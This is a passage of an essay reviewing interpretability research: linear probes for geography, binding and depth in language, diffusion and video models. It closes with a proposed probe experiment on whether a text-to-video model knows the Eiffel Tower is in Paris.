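To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country at a time left out. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the share was 0.07 with the country included in training and 0.16 with it left out. The probes tended to place a missing country correctly relative to the rest of the world, but not at its exact location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak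 evidence that the model had learned some of the geography.

They also found individual neurons whose activity tracked location. When they switched one off in the smallest model, the probability of "Europe" as the next word after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in" fell to about a seventh of its original value. This is some evidence that the model uses the location information, although they listed only the ten passages that the change affected most. The probes did much worse within a single city. For places in New York, the best R² from a linear probe was 0.36, and when a whole borough was left out of the training data, the probes barely beat guessing.

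In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) challenged the claim by running the same kind of probe on static word vectors. These summarise which words tend to appear near each other, and a word's vector is the same in every sentence. The table compares two kinds of static vector with Llama-2's activations on 5,984 held-out places. GloVe has a vector for each word in a place's name, and Wikipedia2Vec has one for each Wikipedia article.

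| What the probe uses | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, the place's article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Llama-2 was clearly better, but mostly at putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location of a place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96, higher than any probe in the table. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, all the probes did worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the typical longitude error for Llama-2 was 152 degrees, nearly halfway round the world.

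The continent test is harsh because a probe trained on no places in the Americas has to extrapolate to how the model encodes them. Longitude causes a separate problem. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that longitude forms a loop, whereas a linear probe treats 179° east and 179° west as far apart.

We should expect word statistics to contain a rough map of places. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and that this is enough for linear probes to recover coordinates. Regional spellings and names also help. Barenholtz found that the vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British forms such as "learnt", and the vectors for western places were closer to those for the names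 of American universities.

But a network could still build a real map from word statistics, just as a surveyor builds one from measured angles. Llama-2's activations also contain more information about a place's location than its country. After Barenholtz removed everything that a place's country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Static word vectors accounted for only part of this.

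A coordinate probe like this one is too imprecise to show whether the model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Its typical error is larger than the distance from Paris to Marseille, so it could easily put a Paris landmark in Lyon. The model also doesn't need coordinates to represent the tower's location. A feature that was active for everything in Paris would be closer to that fact than an accurate latitude, so sorting landmarks only by city would not count against the model. The more serious worry is that the model sorts them by shared vocabulary, in which case the feature might also be active for berets.

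### Which person lives in which country

A latitude probe reads a property of one place, but the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris combines two concepts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes for such combinations. They gave language models short texts about several people, such as one in which Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Japan. A text with the homes swapped contains the same names and countries, so a probe must also detect which person goes with which country.

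They therefore looked for a part of the activations in which two words have similar vectors if the text connects them. If the text says that Greg lives in Italy, "Greg" should be closer to "Italy" than to "Japan" there. The method pairs each country with the closest name and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish texts.

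This kind of probe can distinguish what a text says from what usually goes together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) compares a newer method with that of Feng and colleagues. It uses texts in which, for example, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. The correct pairing is therefore the CEO with "female", even though CEOs are stereotypically male.

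The probes don't detect the relation in the activations, though. They output LivesIn when one of the words is a country and WorksAs when one is a job. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), earlier studies found that language models typically connect such words using an order ID, a signal that marks words as belonging to the first group in the text, the second, and so on. Such a signal would connect the tower with the city in both "the Eiffel Tower rising over Paris" and "a model of Paris in the Eiffel Tower's gift shop".

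These probes also detect information given in the text, but the prompt "a street in Paris" doesn't mention the tower. They would be more useful for a prompt that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the Colosseum in Paris, because they could show whether the text encoder had confused the two buildings. If it had, a clip with the tower in Paris would not be evidence about the denoiser.

### Depth and motion

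The most relevant probing experiment on a denoiser tested for depth rather than geography. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion, which learned from flat images, internally represents which parts of a scene are near and which are far. They generated 1,000 images, kept 617 suitable ones, and used other software to estimate each image's depth and outline its main object. They then trained linear probes on the activations of the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 steps.

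To score the outlines, they used the Dice coefficient, which is 0 if two shapes don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly:

Dice = 2 × (shared area) / (area of one shape + area of the other)

At the last step, the probes averaged 0.85 on held-out images. The best score on a randomised network with the same design was 0.30, so most of the probes' success depended on what the trained network had learned. The probes could already recover the object's outline at the second step, when a person would see almost nothing but noise in the unfinished image.

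To move the object, they then kept the prompt and starting noise the same and adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's outline had shifted by about 100 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide. In the finished images, the object's median overlap with the new outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a baseline. Changing the depth map in the same way also changed the depth of the finished scene. The denoiser therefore uses these activations when it generates the image.

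Depth is an easier case than the tower's location because training directly rewards a denoiser for computing depth, as it does for a ball's speed. But the experiment shows that the method works on a denoiser, so it is reasonable to try it on cities.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed two families of video model, VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2, a successor to the model in which Garrido and colleagues found object permanence. Neither family generates video from text. The researchers avoided the kind of generator used in text-to-video products because it spreads its computation over many denoising steps, and they warn that it may be organised differently inside.

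They trained probes to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then fell again towards the output. Probing only a model's last layer could therefore miss much of the information in the model.

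A ball's direction of motion was also easy to decode but hard to change. When Joseph and colleagues pushed the activations along a single probe direction, the decoded motion stayed more than 80 degrees away from the target. They got it to within half a degree only by pushing along all of the dozens of directions they had found. The information about motion was also almost entirely separate from the information the model used to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. If a video model stored the tower's city in a similar way, one probe might decode the city for street scenes but fail for views from the top.

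### Recall that goes wrong or stays hidden

Even if we found the circuit that retrieves the tower when a prompt mentions Paris, its workings might not show whether it retrieves a fact or an association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this doubt in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They put 12,293 factual questions to the language model LLaMA-3-8B, which answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In 1,406 cases the change was larger than the average for correct answers, so they classed these errors as driven by an association with the subject.

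Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use this link to complete a true sentence about his life or to say, wrongly, that he was born there. (The researchers' own "true" sentence says that he studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there and studied elsewhere, so the example is an error of the very kind they describe.)

The association-driven errors and the correct answers depended on the same parts of the network. The way the researchers selected the errors guarantees some of this similarity, but the similarity also appeared when they corrupted states they hadn't used for the selection. Methods for detecting errors from a model's internal states scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on the association-driven errors, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. These errors were also far more common for famous subjects, and the Eiffel Tower is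 very famous.

Retrieving the tower from memory doesn't show that the model has the location fact, since the model may retrieve a false answer in the same way. But a sceptic can't assume that real facts would have a separate mechanism. The Obama case lacks the specified relation that the sceptic demands, because the same link leads to Chicago whether the sentence is about where he worked or where he was born.

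Conversely, a model can contain information that its output doesn't show. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect what a user's request would require of a language model, such as looking something up or changing a record. The probes got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, depending on the model. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests in words. This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models got only four examples. But Choo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models gave wrong answers to factual questions even though their activations contained the right ones.

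Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when the text included misleading instructions or invited a gender stereotype. The models' answers were sometimes unfaithful to the text, but the probes still decoded correct propositions.

Video models' activations may also contain information that their predictions don't show. Garrido and colleagues found that models trained to predict pixels performed around chance at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones. VideoMAE-v2 is a model of this type, yet Joseph and colleagues trained probes that could make the distinction from the activations of its largest version. The probes learned from labelled examples, so some of the ability may have come from the probes rather than the model.

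A missing tower is therefore weak evidence that a text-to-video model lacks the location fact. The street might have no view of the tower, or the model might have rendered the scene badly. The fact could also be dormant, in Chalmers's sense, and this prompt might not have activated it. In that case, a probe on the activations would miss it too.

### A probe for the tower's city

No published study seems to have trained a probe to read a landmark's city from a text-to-video model's activations. An experimenter could do this with an open model such as MiniMax H3, starting with ten cities and a dozen landmarks in each. Each prompt would name a landmark but not its city, so landmarks whose names give away the city, such as Tokyo Tower, would be excluded. The training set would also need prompts about umbrellas and bicycles, labelled "no particular city". The experimenter would leave the Eiffel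 Tower and a few other landmarks from each city out of the training set.

The first probe would use the text encoder's vectors. The probe would probably succeed because the encoder is a language model, so the controls matter more than the score. The experimenter should run the same test on static word vectors, then test the trained probe on the encoder's vectors for "beret" and "Montparnasse Tower". A probe that detects location should assign berets to no particular city and the Montparnasse Tower, an ordinary-looking skyscraper, to Paris. A probe that detects what is typical of Paris would probably do the reverse.

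Probing the denoiser is harder, because in H3 the text and the video pass through it as one sequence. If a probe detected "Paris" there, the information might have come only from the encoder. But developers who use classifier-free guidance also train their denoisers to work with an empty prompt, so the experimenter could take real footage of each landmark, crop out its surroundings, add some noise, and run the denoiser on it without text. Any information about the city would then have to come from the footage or the denoiser's weights.

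The Eiffel Tower is a good landmark to hold out of the probe's training data, because many other famous buildings in Paris are made of pale stone. A probe that had only learned to detect pale stone would fail on a close-up of the tower's iron girders. If the probe classified the close-up as Paris, and probes on the compressed footage and on an untrained denoiser did not, the denoiser would have to contain something that groups the tower with the stone buildings. The denoiser could have learned that grouping as a mere association from films that cut from one Paris landmark to another, so the experimenter would still need to find out how the denoiser uses it.

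The next step is to return to the prompt "the Eiffel Tower from a nearby street" and change the activations h while the clip is being generated:

h′ = h + α · (w_Rome − w_Paris)

w_Rome and w_Paris are the probe's weights for the two cities, and α sets the size of the push. If the state encodes the landmark's location, the push should make the streets Roman and leave the tower intact. A push of the same size in a random direction should not do this. Given what Joseph and colleagues found, a failure with one pair of directions would be only weak evidence that the state doesn't encode location, so the experimenter should remove those directions, train further probes on what remains of the state, and push along all the directions together.

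Even if pushing the activations toward "Rome" moves the tower there, the push could work like adding "in Rome" to the prompt, as with edits to the encoder. A better test would use the model's own mistakes, such as putting Parisian streets around Blackpool Tower. If the probe reads "Paris" only in the runs with that mistake, and removing what it detects also removes the Parisian streets, then the model is using that information to place the tower. If the probe reads "Blackpool" every time, the model contains the right city but isn't using it.
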